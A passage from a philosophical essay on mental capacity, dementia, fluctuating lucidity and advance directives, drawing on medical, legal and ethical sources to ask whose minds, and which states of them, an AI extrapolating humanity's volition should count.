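A much more accurate test would change the result: at 99.9%, it would wrongly exclude about one person to keep out fifty. But a test can be accurate only if there is a correct answer. Kim (2005), in *When Does Decisional Impairment Become Decisional Incompetence?*, distinguishes measuring someone's abilities from classifying that person as competent or incompetent. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, cut-offs taken from healthy people's scores put 31 of 37 patients below the line on at least one ability, while cut-offs taken from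 experts' judgements put 23 below it, so eight patients were classified differently on the same answers. An AI that could read Walter's mind might settle what he understands, but someone would still have to tell it how much understanding is enough.

### More capacity for higher stakes

Many doctors and ethicists think how much capacity a patient needs depends on what could go wrong. In 1985 the ethicist James Drane proposed three standards. To accept a safe and effective treatment for an acute illness, patients need only be aware of their situation and go along with the treatment. When the benefits are less certain, they must understand the options and choose between them. To make a choice that looks dangerous and irrational to others, they must appreciate its consequences and give reasons that fit their own beliefs and values.

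Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock turned this into a continuous "sliding scale" in their 1989 book *Deciding for Others*. They argued that a standard of competence has to balance respect for people's choices against protection from harm, so a person needs more ability when the expected harm is greater. Appelbaum supports this approach and applies it to a 75-year-old woman who, like C, has gangrene and refuses an amputation. She seems depressed and has grown more confused over the past year. Because she may die, Appelbaum would require relatively strong performance on all four abilities before accepting her refusal.

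On a sliding scale, a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. The philosopher Mark Wicclair criticised this asymmetry in 1991, and many people find it strange, since accepting and refusing involve the same information. Ian Wilks defended it by comparing the patient to a tightrope walker, who may be good enough to cross with a safety net but not without one. The comparison is less convincing than it seems, because removing the net gives others a better reason to stop an unreliable walker but does not make the walker less able to cross.

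Critics also worry that the scale brings back the outcome test. The doctor decides how dangerous a choice is, and a patient who disagrees then faces the harder examination. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert would rather admit that a competent patient can make a seriously irrational decision, and ask openly whether anyone may overrule it. Another option is to keep the required ability fixed and demand stronger evidence of it when the stakes are high. This seems better because it explains why the doctor should take more care over the amputation without implying that the woman's abilities depend on her answer.

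If the decision is the whole future, the stakes could hardly be higher, and the sliding scale seems to require more capacity than anyone has. But each person's influence would be tiny. Suppose the AI's aims affect 8 billion lives, and each of 8 billion people has an equal share in setting them. A rough measure of what depends on one person's share is:

8 billion lives × 1/8 billion = 1 life

Including Walter is about as serious as one major operation by this measure, and counting future generations would raise the figure. The sliding scale exists to protect patients from the consequences of their own choices, but almost none of the risk of including Walter falls on him. Excluding him from the base would not protect him, since everyone else would still shape his future.

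A designer might instead want to protect other people from Walter's influence, but that would make sense only if many people with low capacity pushed the outcome in the same harmful direction. The World Health Organization estimated that 57 million people had dementia in 2021, which is about 0.7% of a base of 8 billion. Nobody has shown that their extrapolated volitions would agree with one another, let alone that they would be harmful.

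### The capacity to vote

Voting is the closest legal precedent, because each voter has a very small share in a decision that affects everyone. Maine's constitution used to bar people from voting if they were under guardianship because of mental illness. In *Doe v. Rowe* (2001), three women in that position challenged the rule, and a federal court struck it down because the rule took the vote from people who understood elections, while people under guardianship for other reasons could keep theirs. The court accepted a much narrower standard, under which people are incompetent to vote only if they understand the nature and effect of voting too poorly to make an individual choice.

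In 2005 Appelbaum, Richard Bonnie and Jason Karlawish based a short interview on this standard, the Competence Assessment Tool for Voting, or CAT-V. *Examining Voting Capacity in Older Adults with and without Cognitive Decline* (Poptsi, Moraitou and colleagues, 2022) describes a Greek version that takes about five minutes. It asks how people will choose the next government, how they will know who has won, and which of two imaginary parties the person would vote for. It then asks the person to compare the parties, explain how the result could affect their own life, and say whether they would want to vote. Each answer scores 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 12. The first three questions cover the *Doe* standard, and the questions about comparing the parties and personal effects go beyond it.

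Appelbaum, Bonnie and Karlawish tested the original on 33 patients with Alzheimer's disease. According to Poptsi and colleagues' summary, patients with very mild to moderate disease kept an adequate ability to vote, but those with severe disease did not. Patients' desire to vote did not depend on their ability to do so. A later Spanish study found that people with moderate disease varied widely. Walter might therefore pass, although he probably could not consent to a medical trial.

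Poptsi and colleagues studied 391 older Greeks and reached a much stricter conclusion, that only people who score more than 28 out of 30 on a common test of memory and orientation have the capacity to vote. That threshold seems far too high. The healthy participants were about sixty-six on average and had more than thirteen years of schooling, while those with Alzheimer's disease were about seventy-seven and had under nine, so age and schooling could explain part of the difference between the groups. The *Doe* standard is whether someone can make a choice, and a person can do that without scoring as well as a healthy, educated adult.

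A capacity test for voting could also do political harm, as American literacy tests did, and several countries have decided not to have one. England uses the functional test for many decisions but not for voting. In 2006, Parliament abolished the common-law rule that barred people from voting because of their mental state. The law also prevents anyone from voting on behalf of a person who lacks capacity, even relatives who make all of that person's other decisions.

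Germany used to bar adults from voting if they had a court-appointed guardian for all their affairs. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against this in January 2019, because the exclusion depended partly on chance. A woman with severe dementia lost her vote if a court appointed a guardian for her, but kept it if she had already given her son a power of attorney. Although the ruling did not forbid every exclusion based on capacity, parliament repealed the rule that year, and more than 80,000 people regained the vote. Spain had restored the vote to about 100,000 people in December 2018. Its law now guarantees the vote to everyone with a disability, with whatever support they need.

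International bodies disagree about whether it is acceptable to test a person's capacity before removing their vote. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian man with manic depression, because he had lost his vote automatically when a court placed him under partial guardianship, without an individual assessment. In 2021 the European Court found no violation in a Spanish case in which a court had assessed a young woman with an intellectual disability before removing her vote. But the United Nations committee on disability rights decided in 2013, in another Hungarian case, that even an individual assessment was discriminatory.

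These reforms are useful evidence about including small groups. The Germans who regained the vote made up little more than 0.1% of the electorate, so including them was unlikely to change a national result. People with dementia would be a larger but still small share of an AI's extrapolation base, at about 0.7%. The reforms are much weaker evidence about including infants and children, who are far more numerous.

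### Legal capacity for everyone

The committee's position comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006. The article recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to exercise them, for example by signing a contract. As Di Fazio and colleagues point out, the article also requires states to provide access to the support people may need to exercise this capacity.

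In General Comment 1 (2014), the committee interpreted this to mean that nobody should lose legal capacity because of poor decision-making skills. It rejected the functional test along with the status and outcome tests. It objected first that states apply the functional test in a way that discriminates against people with disabilities. Under the English Act, for example, a man who weighs information badly because of dementia may lose his right to decide, while a healthy man who weighs it just as badly keeps his. The committee also objected that states using the test presume they can accurately assess the inner workings of the human mind, and then deny a basic right to anyone who fails.

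The committee wants states to replace guardians with support that the person accepts. A supporter might explain a contract, help someone communicate or write down their wishes before a crisis. If real efforts fail to establish what the person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of their will and preferences rather than on a judgement about their best interests. Italy moved partway towards this in 2004, when it allowed judges to appoint a "support administrator" for specific areas of someone's life, leaving the rest to that person.

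Many psychiatrists think the committee went too far. In 2015 Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued that its interpretation could deprive people of treatment, and even of their lives, if doctors had to follow refusals caused by acute illness. Clare, who is manic and about to put her savings into a restaurant, might refuse treatment and lose the money before she recovered. Critics also say that a "best interpretation" of a silent patient's will is still somebody else's decision.

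Defenders of the committee reply that coercion often drives people away from care, that people with disabilities have as much right as others to take risks, and that states have rarely tried good support on a large scale. These are fair points about many patients, but they don't settle what to do about Clare this week if she rejects every supporter. The psychiatrist George Szmukler separates a person's will, meaning their deeper and more lasting commitments, from the preferences they express at the moment, and would generally give priority to the will when the two conflict. This is close to Watson's distinction between valuing and desiring. Szmukler's approach would allow a doctor to treat Clare for the sake of what she cares about, though the doctor would have to judge what that is.

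For an AI, better technology might weaken the committee's objection about reading minds. It would not weaken the objection about discrimination, because a perfectly accurate test could still demand more of people with disabilities than of anyone else. The psychiatrists worry mostly about acting on what patients ask for during a crisis. If Clare were included in the extrapolation base, the AI would act on her extrapolated volition, so it would not have to buy her a restaurant. Extrapolation could be a very powerful form of support, and Article 12 then fits equal inclusion better than it fits hospital medicine.

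This approach fits least well when a person has hardly any will for others to interpret. Joseph Saikewicz, who had a profound intellectual disability, could have shown a supporter that he was frightened or in pain, but not what he wanted for other people.

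## People who are lucid only some of the time

Unlike Saikewicz, many people can say clearly what they want for part of the day or part of the year, but at other times are confused or want something very different. A doctor can handle this by assessing a person's capacity to make one decision at one time. An AI that gives each person a single place in its extrapolation base has to decide which of that person's states to extrapolate from.

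### From minutes to months

Delirium is sudden confusion with a physical cause, such as an infection, an operation or a new drug. It comes on over hours or days, varies during the day and usually clears within days or weeks, though it can last longer in people who already have dementia. On Tuesday a man with pneumonia may accuse the nurses of poisoning him, and the following Monday he may apologise. His case is fairly easy, because he had settled views before the illness and will probably have them again soon.

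In dementia with Lewy bodies, a disease in which protein deposits build up in nerve cells, the changes are quicker and recur. The consensus criteria in *Diagnosis and management of dementia with Lewy bodies* list fluctuation as a core feature and describe it as typically delirium-like. *Characterization of symptoms and determinants of disease burden in dementia* reports some sign of fluctuation in 73 patients, about three-quarters of its cohort. Carers said the fluctuations lasted an hour or less for 54 of the 73, and 26 had them more than once a day. Some fluctuations are slower. One carer interviewed for *Understanding the nature and impact of cognitive fluctuations and sleep disturbances* described a man who was well for about half of each week.

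Lapses in lucidity can have a cause as simple as low blood pressure. *Cognitive fluctuations in Parkinson's disease dementia* (Riley and Espay, 2018) describes an 86-year-old man whose blood pressure was taken repeatedly during an appointment. He became unresponsive when it was 72/48, and began to recover as soon as he lay flat and it rose to 84/56.

Bipolar episodes last much longer, typically weeks or months, and many people are well for long periods between them. They also have a different kind of effect. Clare is wide awake and can explain her plans at length, but her mania has changed what she thinks is worth doing.

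This difference matters a great deal for an AI that reads brains. A sleeping woman still has her values, and a good enough readout would find them. If confusion mainly stops someone from using what is still in her brain, when the AI reads her brain may matter less than talking to her would suggest. A perfect readout of Clare would still show that she wants the restaurant.

### Unexpected lucidity in late dementia

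People whose dementia is so advanced that nobody expects them to converse again sometimes become lucid. In 2019 George Mashour and colleagues defined paradoxical lucidity as unexpected, spontaneous and meaningful communication from a patient who had apparently lost the capacity for it permanently. When it happens shortly before death, researchers often call it terminal lucidity. Infobae's *Por qué algunos pacientes con demencia recuperan una lucidez repentina* (2026) recounts one carer's story of her mother, who had not used the family's names for months. On the day she died, the mother took off her oxygen mask and said hello to the carer's husband, Joe.

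*Spontaneous Remission of Dementia Before Death* (Batthyány and Greyson, 2021) reports 124 cases in which a patient with dementia became lucid, collected through an online survey of nurses, relatives and others who had witnessed one in the past year. Two-thirds of the patients had been unresponsive or unconscious most of the time. Witnesses rated 79% as clear, coherent and almost normal in conversation during the episode. Half the episodes lasted about an hour or less, and 69 of the 124 patients died within a day.

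That link with death is much weaker in Kim, Bangerter and colleagues' *Spouse and Child Caregivers' Experiences of Lucid Episodes in Dementia* (2025), which surveyed 387 spouses and adult children from an online community of dementia carers. Of these carers, 57% had witnessed an episode. They described 412 episodes, of which 56% lasted under ten minutes and only about 11% fell in the last week of life. Many of the patients were still alive, but even among bereaved carers the last-week figure was only 15% for children and 22% for spouses. Recruitment probably explains much of the gap, since Batthyány and Greyson approached hospices and palliative care units, and 45 of their respondents had heard of the survey through publications or lectures on terminal lucidity. About a third of the episodes in Kim and colleagues' sample involved people who had moderate difficulty at most beforehand, so some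 of these may have been ordinary good days.

Estimates of how common these episodes are vary widely. In *Prevalence and patterns of unexpected lucidity*, Levin and colleagues (2026) put the prevalence at 43.6%, based on a national American survey of 5,940 people who had observed someone with dementia. A doctor who observed 100 consecutive deaths in a New Zealand hospice found six cases, and a search of records for 338 deaths at a Korean hospital also found six. Those patients had many different illnesses, so the figures are not directly comparable. Gallardo, Rudnisky and Coni (2026) say in *Lucidity* that families also spend more time with patients and interpret episodes more broadly than health workers do. In one study they review, only one of 443 events reported by health workers met the criteria for an episode. But that study required the improvement to last more than 24 hours, which would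 exclude about 97% of the episodes in Kim and colleagues' survey.

Nearly all this evidence depends on what carers remember. Kim and colleagues asked for the most memorable episodes, which are unlikely to be typical. Bereaved relatives may also embellish a story as they retell it, although Batthyány and Greyson found that professionals and families gave similar answers.

The US National Institute on Aging has funded six studies to get better evidence. One of them, *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia* (Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues, 2025), asked carers to keep a log rather than recall episodes later. The carers of 93 of the 151 patients reported 267 episodes, some of them after music, emotional distress or a change of medication. Only about one in nine eligible patients took part, and the carers still decided what counted as clarity.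 Andrea Gilmore-Bykovskyi said on Science Friday that her team avoids relying on carers' judgment by filming people with advanced dementia for trained reviewers to study. In 2025 the team published the first prospective study based on direct observation. Other researchers are combining video with recordings of the brain's electrical activity, but nobody yet knows what causes the episodes.

Mashour and colleagues suggested that some abilities survive in severe dementia but the brain can't ordinarily use them. If so, an AI might find abilities in a scan of Walter's brain that don't show in his conversation. It can learn less from the lucid episodes themselves. A greeting shows that a woman recognises her son-in-law, and perhaps that she is fond of him, but it doesn't show that she could assess her own wants.

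### Wills, waiting and the longer view

Judges faced this problem long ago in disputes over wills. Someone who usually lacks the capacity to make a will can still make a valid one in a lucid interval, a period in which the capacity returns. In 1793 an English court considered the will of a Mrs Cartwright, whose attendants had untied her hands so that she could write. She paced the room and threw torn-up drafts into the fire, but the will she finished was sensible, and the judge took this as evidence that she had been lucid. The same reasoning would make it much harder to show that someone with eccentric wishes had been lucid.

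The modern test for capacity to make a will comes from *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870). According to *Testamentary capacity assessment in dementia using artificial intelligence*, people must understand what a will does, what they own and who has a claim on them, and no delusion may influence who gets what. In *Lucid Intervals* (2017), the Canadian lawyer Suzana Popovic-Montag explains that anyone defending a will made in a lucid interval faces a heavier burden of proof. Such wills can still succeed, as one did in Alberta in *Re Zukas Estate*.

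It is doubtful that dementia allows intervals of this kind. *Cognitive Fluctuations and the Lucid Interval in Dementia* (Shulman and colleagues, 2015) reviews the clinical evidence. According to a summary on All About Estates, fluctuations are small and very short, and mostly affect attention and alertness rather than memory, planning or judgement. A woman who seems brighter may follow a conversation better without recovering her grasp of what she owns. Ruth, who is clear-headed on most mornings, may therefore have changed less since the previous evening than her family thinks.

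If a decision can wait, waiting is often better than arguing about whether the person is in a lucid interval. England's Mental Capacity Act requires anyone deciding for a person to consider whether that person is likely to regain capacity, and when. A hospital can postpone a routine hernia operation until a patient's delirium clears, though it can't postpone an emergency. An AI could wait a month to assess what the man with pneumonia wants, with almost no harm from the delay.

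Some decisions recur too often to be postponed until the person is lucid, and English judges have handled these differently. In 2018 Mr Justice Cohen held that a woman known as CDM had the capacity to manage her diabetes at some times and not at others, which left her carers to judge each decision as it arose. When the question returned to court in 2019, Mr Justice Newton treated managing the disease as one continuing decision, because her diet, blood tests, insulin and hospital visits all depended on one another. He found that she lacked the capacity to make it. Sir Mark Hedley also considered capacity over time that year in the case of a young man known as PWK, comparing his situation with managing money, where a decision may be needed when the person is unable to make it.

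The decision-by-decision approach suits Ruth better than the longer view, which protects people from their confused decisions by denying them authority even when they are lucid. Under a threshold scheme, the longer view would probably exclude her altogether. Contributing to an extrapolation base is more like making a will than managing diabetes, because the AI can choose to read her volition when she is lucid, and later confusion can't undo that reading.

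### Telling others to overrule you

People with episodic illnesses can sometimes settle the matter in advance. In a self-binding directive, a person who is well consents to treatment during a future episode, even if they refuse it at the time. Clare could ask her psychiatrist to admit her to hospital after a third night without sleep, whatever she says then. Such a directive is also called a Ulysses contract, after Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances it was written for. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, while German law has no explicit provision for them.

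The best evidence of what patients think comes from Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed a survey for a British charity, 77% supported such directives, 13% were undecided and 10% were opposed. Gergel and colleagues analysed the reasons 565 of them gave. Of the 463 supporters among these, 89% said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Of the 65 opponents, 40% said their thinking during an episode can still be valid. One opponent said they enjoyed being manic and got important things done in that state, but did not expect to convince a psychiatrist of it.

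The result needs some caution because only 5.6% of the people contacted completed a questionnaire, and the question opened with a statement that some people thought the idea was good. People can also fill in a long survey more easily when they are well, so the answers probably came mostly from people between episodes.

### Four ways to read one person

In the notation introduced earlier, the AI extrapolates mᵢ(tᵢ), the state of person i's mind at time tᵢ. There are at least four rules for choosing what to read:

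- The snapshot rule takes whatever state the person is in on the snapshot date.
- The averaging rule samples the person's mind over a period and counts each want in proportion to the time they hold it.
- The best-moment rule takes the state in which their reflective capacity, cᵢ(t), is highest.
- The endorsement rule takes the state that the person, when lucid, says should speak for them.

Suppose Ruth's dementia has progressed and she is now lucid only from nine to eleven each morning. Then she wants A, a rule that no machine may ever impersonate a dead person. For the rest of the day she asks for her late husband and wants B, a machine that talks to her in his voice. An AI should first correct her belief that he is alive, just as it would tell Fred where the diamond is. Suppose it does, and in the evening she still wants to hear him.

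| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot, between nine and eleven | 1 | 0 |
| Snapshot, at any other time | 0 | 1 |
| Average over the day | 1/12 | 11/12 |
| Best moment | 1 | 0 |
| Endorsement, if she chooses her mornings | 1 | 0 |

If the AI reads Ruth at a random hour, it has a one in twelve chance of finding that she wants A. If it read many people like her, each at a random hour, the results would come close to the average. Reading everyone at the same instant would not have this effect. When it is ten on a winter morning in London, it is seven in the evening in Tokyo, so the AI would read English patients while they were lucid and Japanese patients while they were confused.

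Averaging removes this accident, but the result depends on how the designer counts. Leaving out eight hours of sleep raises the weight of A from 1/12 to 1/8. If the designer also weights each hour of the full day by capacity, with invented scores of 0.8 when she is lucid and 0.2 otherwise, A gets:

(2 × 0.8) / (2 × 0.8 + 22 × 0.2) = 1.6/6 ≈ 27%

A worse problem is that the length of a state mostly reflects the progress of the disease. If Ruth's clear period shrinks to one hour, the simple average halves the weight of A, although she is as sure of it as ever.

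### Who says which state is best

The best-moment rule avoids that problem, but someone has to decide what "best" means. Ruth would do best on a memory test in the mornings. Clare might do best on a verbal fluency test when she is mildly manic, and a depressed woman may insist that she alone sees her life accurately. A designer who chooses the measure therefore partly chooses which self will count. Asking for the "true" self is no safer, because people tend to see someone's true self in whatever agrees with their own moral views, as the psychologists George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in 2014.

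The endorsement rule answers this objection by letting each person choose which of their states takes priority. Most of the people in Gergel and colleagues' survey would choose their well selves, but the opponent who valued being manic could choose differently. Under a best-moment rule, the designer makes that choice for them.

Critics can reply that this doesn't settle the question, because someone must still decide which state to consult the person in. A supporter of self-binding in the survey described having suicidal desires during episodes and being "convinced they are my true desires". If people endorse their current desires in each state, consulting them only when they are lucid assumes that their lucid desires are the ones that count.

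However, one of the two endorsements is often better informed than the other. Respondents had lived with their diagnosis for nearly thirteen years on average, and many had seen what happened when others did or didn't act on what they wanted while ill. During an episode, people may wrongly deny that they are ill. An AI could give both the well Clare and the manic Clare an accurate account of her past episodes and ask each of them again. If the manic Clare then agreed with the well Clare, nobody would have to rank the two states. If the two still disagreed, the AI would have found a real conflict in her volition. It could then follow the view she returns to after every recovery, though some people would reject this judgement in favour of stability.

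Ruth needs information too, because in the morning she may not remember what her evenings are like. The AI could describe them before asking her in which state her wishes should count. She might answer that machines should not impersonate the dead, but that someone may play her old recordings of her husband after dark. This answer differs from both A and B, and it takes account of the hours when she is frightened.

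The endorsement rule requires a lucid period long enough for the person to consider the question. Most of the episodes in Kim and colleagues' survey would allow time for little more than a greeting. For people whose only lucid periods are that short, any endorsement would have to come from before the disease took hold.

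## People whose capacity is in lasting decline

An endorsement made before the disease is hard to apply if the person no longer seems to want what they endorsed. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in apparently random order and couldn't remember people's names, yet Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, following the document would mean letting her die even though she was enjoying her life.

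### Dworkin's case for the earlier Margo

Dworkin thinks the doctors should follow the document. He calls the authority of such earlier wishes precedent autonomy, and defends it with two arguments that Matilda Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, reconstructs. The argument from autonomy begins by asking why we let people make choices that are bad for them. It can't be that people always know their own interests best, since many smokers don't. Dworkin's answer is that choosing lets people live by their own sense of what matters. He then reasons as follows:

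1. Respecting people's autonomy means protecting their ability to shape their lives by their own sense of what matters.
2. Margo has lost that ability for good.
3. When she last used it on this question, she refused treatment.
4. So respecting her autonomy means letting her die.

Someone might accept this and still think that kindness favours the antibiotics. Dworkin disagrees, because he thinks people have two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in things we do because we enjoy them, such as Margo's painting. Critical interests are in things that make a life better as a whole, such as raising children well. His argument from welfare is:

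1. What is best for Margo depends above all on her critical interests.
2. She can no longer form an opinion about them, because that requires thinking about her life as a whole.
3. She still has them, and the document records her last opinion about them.
4. So letting her die is also best for her.

This argument works only if something can be bad for people who never notice it, which is plausible. If a novelist asks a friend to burn her unfinished drafts and he publishes them after she has lost her memory, he seems to wrong her. But burning the drafts would not have deprived the novelist of anything she could still enjoy, whereas following Margo's document would take away all the days Margo has left.

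### The case for the present Margo

Rebecca Dresser, an American legal scholar, replied to Dworkin in 1995. She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin does about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take life one day at a time. She also pointed out that people sign advance directives without knowing much about dementia, and that Margo can't amend hers now that she has found out what it is like. She thought the doctors should go by Margo's present experience, which gives them every reason to treat her. A passage in *Remaining True to Ourselves* puts a similar view more bluntly, calling it nonsense to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

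Dresser's point about information has some support. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), fifteen people worked through five rounds of scenarios to train an AI agent to make medical decisions for them, and nine revised at least one preference in the process. One participant found that small details in a scenario could change their choice. Margo's document may therefore be a better record of what she thought on the day she signed it than of what she would have thought after an hour's discussion.

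Present experience can't be all that matters. A lifelong vegetarian with dementia may enjoy eating sausages from other people's plates. If only her present experience counts, her care home should serve her sausages, but many families would find that a betrayal.

Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's reasoning but disagrees with him about what Margo has lost. If a patient can still value things, she can still have critical interests, and others can respect her autonomy by helping her act on them. This view protects only patients who still value something. Firlik's description leaves it unclear whether Margo values her painting or merely likes it. If she would be ashamed to paint badly, or would think it a mistake to give up painting, Jaworska's argument applies to her.

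Matilda Carter suggests that Dworkin could answer by comparing dementia to a powerful hallucinogen. Someone on the drug may express values that are not really theirs, and dementia alters the mind too, so Margo's new values might not be authentic either. But the drug wears off, which weakens the comparison. We discount what people say under its influence partly because they will soon be able to disown it, and Margo will not recover to disown her painting.

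Carter's own proposal adapts the philosopher John Christman's idea that a want is authentic if the person is not alienated from it. People's lives rarely follow a plan, and people often stop caring about things that once seemed central to them, so a break with the past doesn't make a value inauthentic. Carter therefore thinks decision-makers should ask what the patient would authentically prefer in light of her present settled dispositions as well as her past decisions. In a simple case where a painless treatment would save a contented patient's life, Carter would overrule the document.

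### Whether the document binds someone else

A more radical objection is that the woman who signed the document no longer exists. On a view Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s, what matters in survival is a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits. If dementia breaks enough of the links, the Margo who paints is a different person from the one who signed. The signer then may not refuse antibiotics for her, just as she may not refuse them for a stranger because she would hate to live like that stranger.

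Few people apply this view consistently. If the earlier Margo were gone, her pension should stop and her husband would be a widower. Allen Buchanan argued in 1988 that a person needs very little psychological continuity to survive, and that a patient without even that would probably not be a person at all, so the document would not bind some other person. David DeGrazia and others hold that we are living human organisms, in which case Margo is the same individual as before. Relatives tend to agree that the person is still there, though this depends on the disease. In a 2015 study, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 family members of people with neurodegenerative diseases and found that changes in moral character made patients seem like different people far more than memory loss did.

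If the objection succeeded, it would simplify an AI's task. The earlier Margo would be dead, and CEV does not extrapolate the dead. The present Margo would be a living human, included in her own right, and the AI would have no reason to consult the document. Someone who thinks the earlier Margo's convictions should still count for something has to hold that the two are the same person, or close enough.

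### What people with dementia can still tell others

Jaworska's position depends partly on facts about patients. In an early study published in 2001, Lynn Feinberg and Carol Whitlatch interviewed 51 people with mild to moderate cognitive impairment, who scored between 13 and 26 out of 30 on a common test of memory and orientation, and repeated the questions about a week later. The participants gave consistent answers about their daily preferences and about how much they wanted to be involved in decisions. The study tested consistency only over a week, so it can't show whether the answers matched what they had wanted ten years earlier, or whether the preferences amounted to values.

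Later work suggests that relatives underestimate how much people with cognitive impairment still care about their values. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2009 study by Whitlatch and others of 267 pairs, each made up of a person with cognitive impairment and a relative. The relatives could generally tell which values mattered to the person, but on 16 of the 24 items they significantly underestimated how much. That is a good reason to ask Walter himself while he can still answer.

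None of this helps much when someone has severe dementia. They may show pleasure, fear or affection, but a carer has to infer everything else.

### Which mind the AI should read

Each side of the dispute gives an AI a different rule for choosing tᵢ, the time at which it reads a person's mind.

| View | What the AI extrapolates | Result for Margo's pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Her mind when she was last competent | Let her die |
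| Dresser | Her present experience, mainly as a guide to her welfare | Treat her |
| Jaworska | Her present values, with help in acting on them | Treat her, if she still values something in her life |
| Matilda Carter | Her present settled dispositions, informed by her past | Treat her |

Dworkin gives authority to a person's most recent use of her ability to judge her life, so the AI should read Margo as she was shortly before she lost that ability, even if her mind was sharper earlier. If she reasoned fastest at thirty but changed her religion at sixty, the AI should go by her later religion.

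Whether an AI reads a person's present mind or their past one can matter more than whether it uses a threshold or weights. Walter has an invented capacity score of 0.35 now and might have scored 0.95 at sixty-five. With a threshold of 0.5, an AI that reads his present mind excludes him, while one that reads his earlier mind counts him fully. A designer who adopted Dworkin's rule could therefore keep a high threshold and still include nearly everyone with dementia, but would exclude people such as Joseph Saikewicz, who never had the required capacity.

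A doctor has to choose between the earlier Margo's wishes and the present Margo's, because she either gets the antibiotics or doesn't. An AI building a target can use both, since most questions about the future have nothing to do with her pneumonia. Suppose the earlier Margo cared about wilderness and would have an influence of 0.8 on that question, while the present Margo has no view on it and so has an influence of 0. If the AI always averages the two, Margo's influence falls to 0.4 only because she no longer has a view. It would be better to average only on questions where both the earlier and the present Margo have a view.

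On a few questions they will conflict. Suppose the AI must decide whether to prolong the lives of contented people with dementia. If the earlier Margo has an influence of 0.8 against and the present one 0.6 in favour, the average is:

(−0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = −0.1

So the two nearly cancel out on a question that concerns her more than almost anyone. CEV generally handles disagreement by keeping options open, and treating Margo does that, because she can still die later but nobody can bring her back if she dies now. Dworkin would object that every extra day is another day of the life she refused. A designer could give the present Margo priority on matters that affect her daily life, and the earlier Margo authority over everything the present Margo no longer has a view about. This sides with Jaworska on the first and gives up very little of what Dworkin wanted on the second. It seems the best division,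 although it fails anyone who cared most about avoiding a life like Margo's.

### If medicine could restore her

A very capable AI might find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so whether Margo's decline is permanent could depend on the AI. If a cure would bring back her old judgement, the AI could treat the pneumonia, cure the dementia and ask her what she wants. Her position would then resemble that of someone with delirium.

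Whether a person's capacity can be restored matters more to whose view should prevail than to who belongs in the base. Suppose two women are as happy as Margo and signed the same document, but only one of them is curable. The curable woman will soon be able to judge her own life, and her recovered self will live with most of what the AI decides. The incurable woman will live with those decisions only as her present self, so her present values deserve more weight in the extrapolation than the curable woman's do.

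A cure may not fully restore Margo if the AI has to fill gaps in her memory from her old letters. If she then agreed with the letters, that would prove little, because the AI would have used them to rebuild her memory.

Hershenov (2016) argues that Dworkin's idea of dignity gives us no reason to cure people with extreme dementia, even if we could. In Hershenov's view, a patient's worth comes from the healthy life that her kind of being is meant to live, whether or not she has ever been rational. This criticism of Dworkin seems too strong, because if a wish to die can survive the loss of capacity, so can a wish to recover, and most people who fear dementia have that wish. The criticism is fair for patients who never had a view about recovery, such as Saikewicz, who could not have had one.

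### Why decline is not childhood in reverse

Theo, who is nine, and Walter have similar scores, and each is more capable at another time in his life. Adults overrule Theo partly for the sake of the man he will become, so it might seem that carers should likewise overrule Walter for the sake of the man he was.

The two cases are not fully symmetrical. Adult Theo will live with the results of what happens now and can be grateful or resentful, while the earlier Walter will never learn what his carers did. The AI can also consult a record of the earlier Walter, but it has no record of adult Theo.

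Former capacity also matters to doctors. Under the rule of substituted judgement, others should decide as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of this rule, the question of what the patient would have chosen with capacity and the moral claim that others ought to follow the answer. The usual defence of the moral claim is that it respects the patient's former autonomy. Walter had that autonomy but Theo has not had it yet, so an AI that extrapolates Theo to adulthood needs a different defence, such as Theo's own wish to grow up.

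Earlier wishes seem to bind later selves only when the earlier self was the more capable one. If Theo swears at nine never to leave his home town, nobody thinks the promise binds him at forty. Defenders of precedent autonomy are therefore ranking selves by capacity, and they need to explain why a happy woman should be denied the antibiotics because her present self ranks lower.

### Dutch and Canadian law

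Courts and parliaments have faced the harder version of Margo's case, in which the document asks a doctor to end the patient's life. In 2016 a nursing-home doctor in The Hague euthanized a woman of seventy-four with advanced Alzheimer's disease. She had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a nursing home, but her wording suggested that she expected to choose the moment herself. After she entered the home, she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes said it was too soon. The doctor concluded that she no longer understood the question, put a sedative in her coffee and did not ask her to confirm the request. During the procedure she moved as if to get up, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

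A court acquitted the doctor of murder in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia who can no longer express a will. The doctor must interpret the request in light of the circumstances and be satisfied that the patient is suffering unbearably. Dutch review committees recorded 336 cases of euthanasia for dementia in 2023, of which only eight involved disease so advanced that the doctor relied on a written request.

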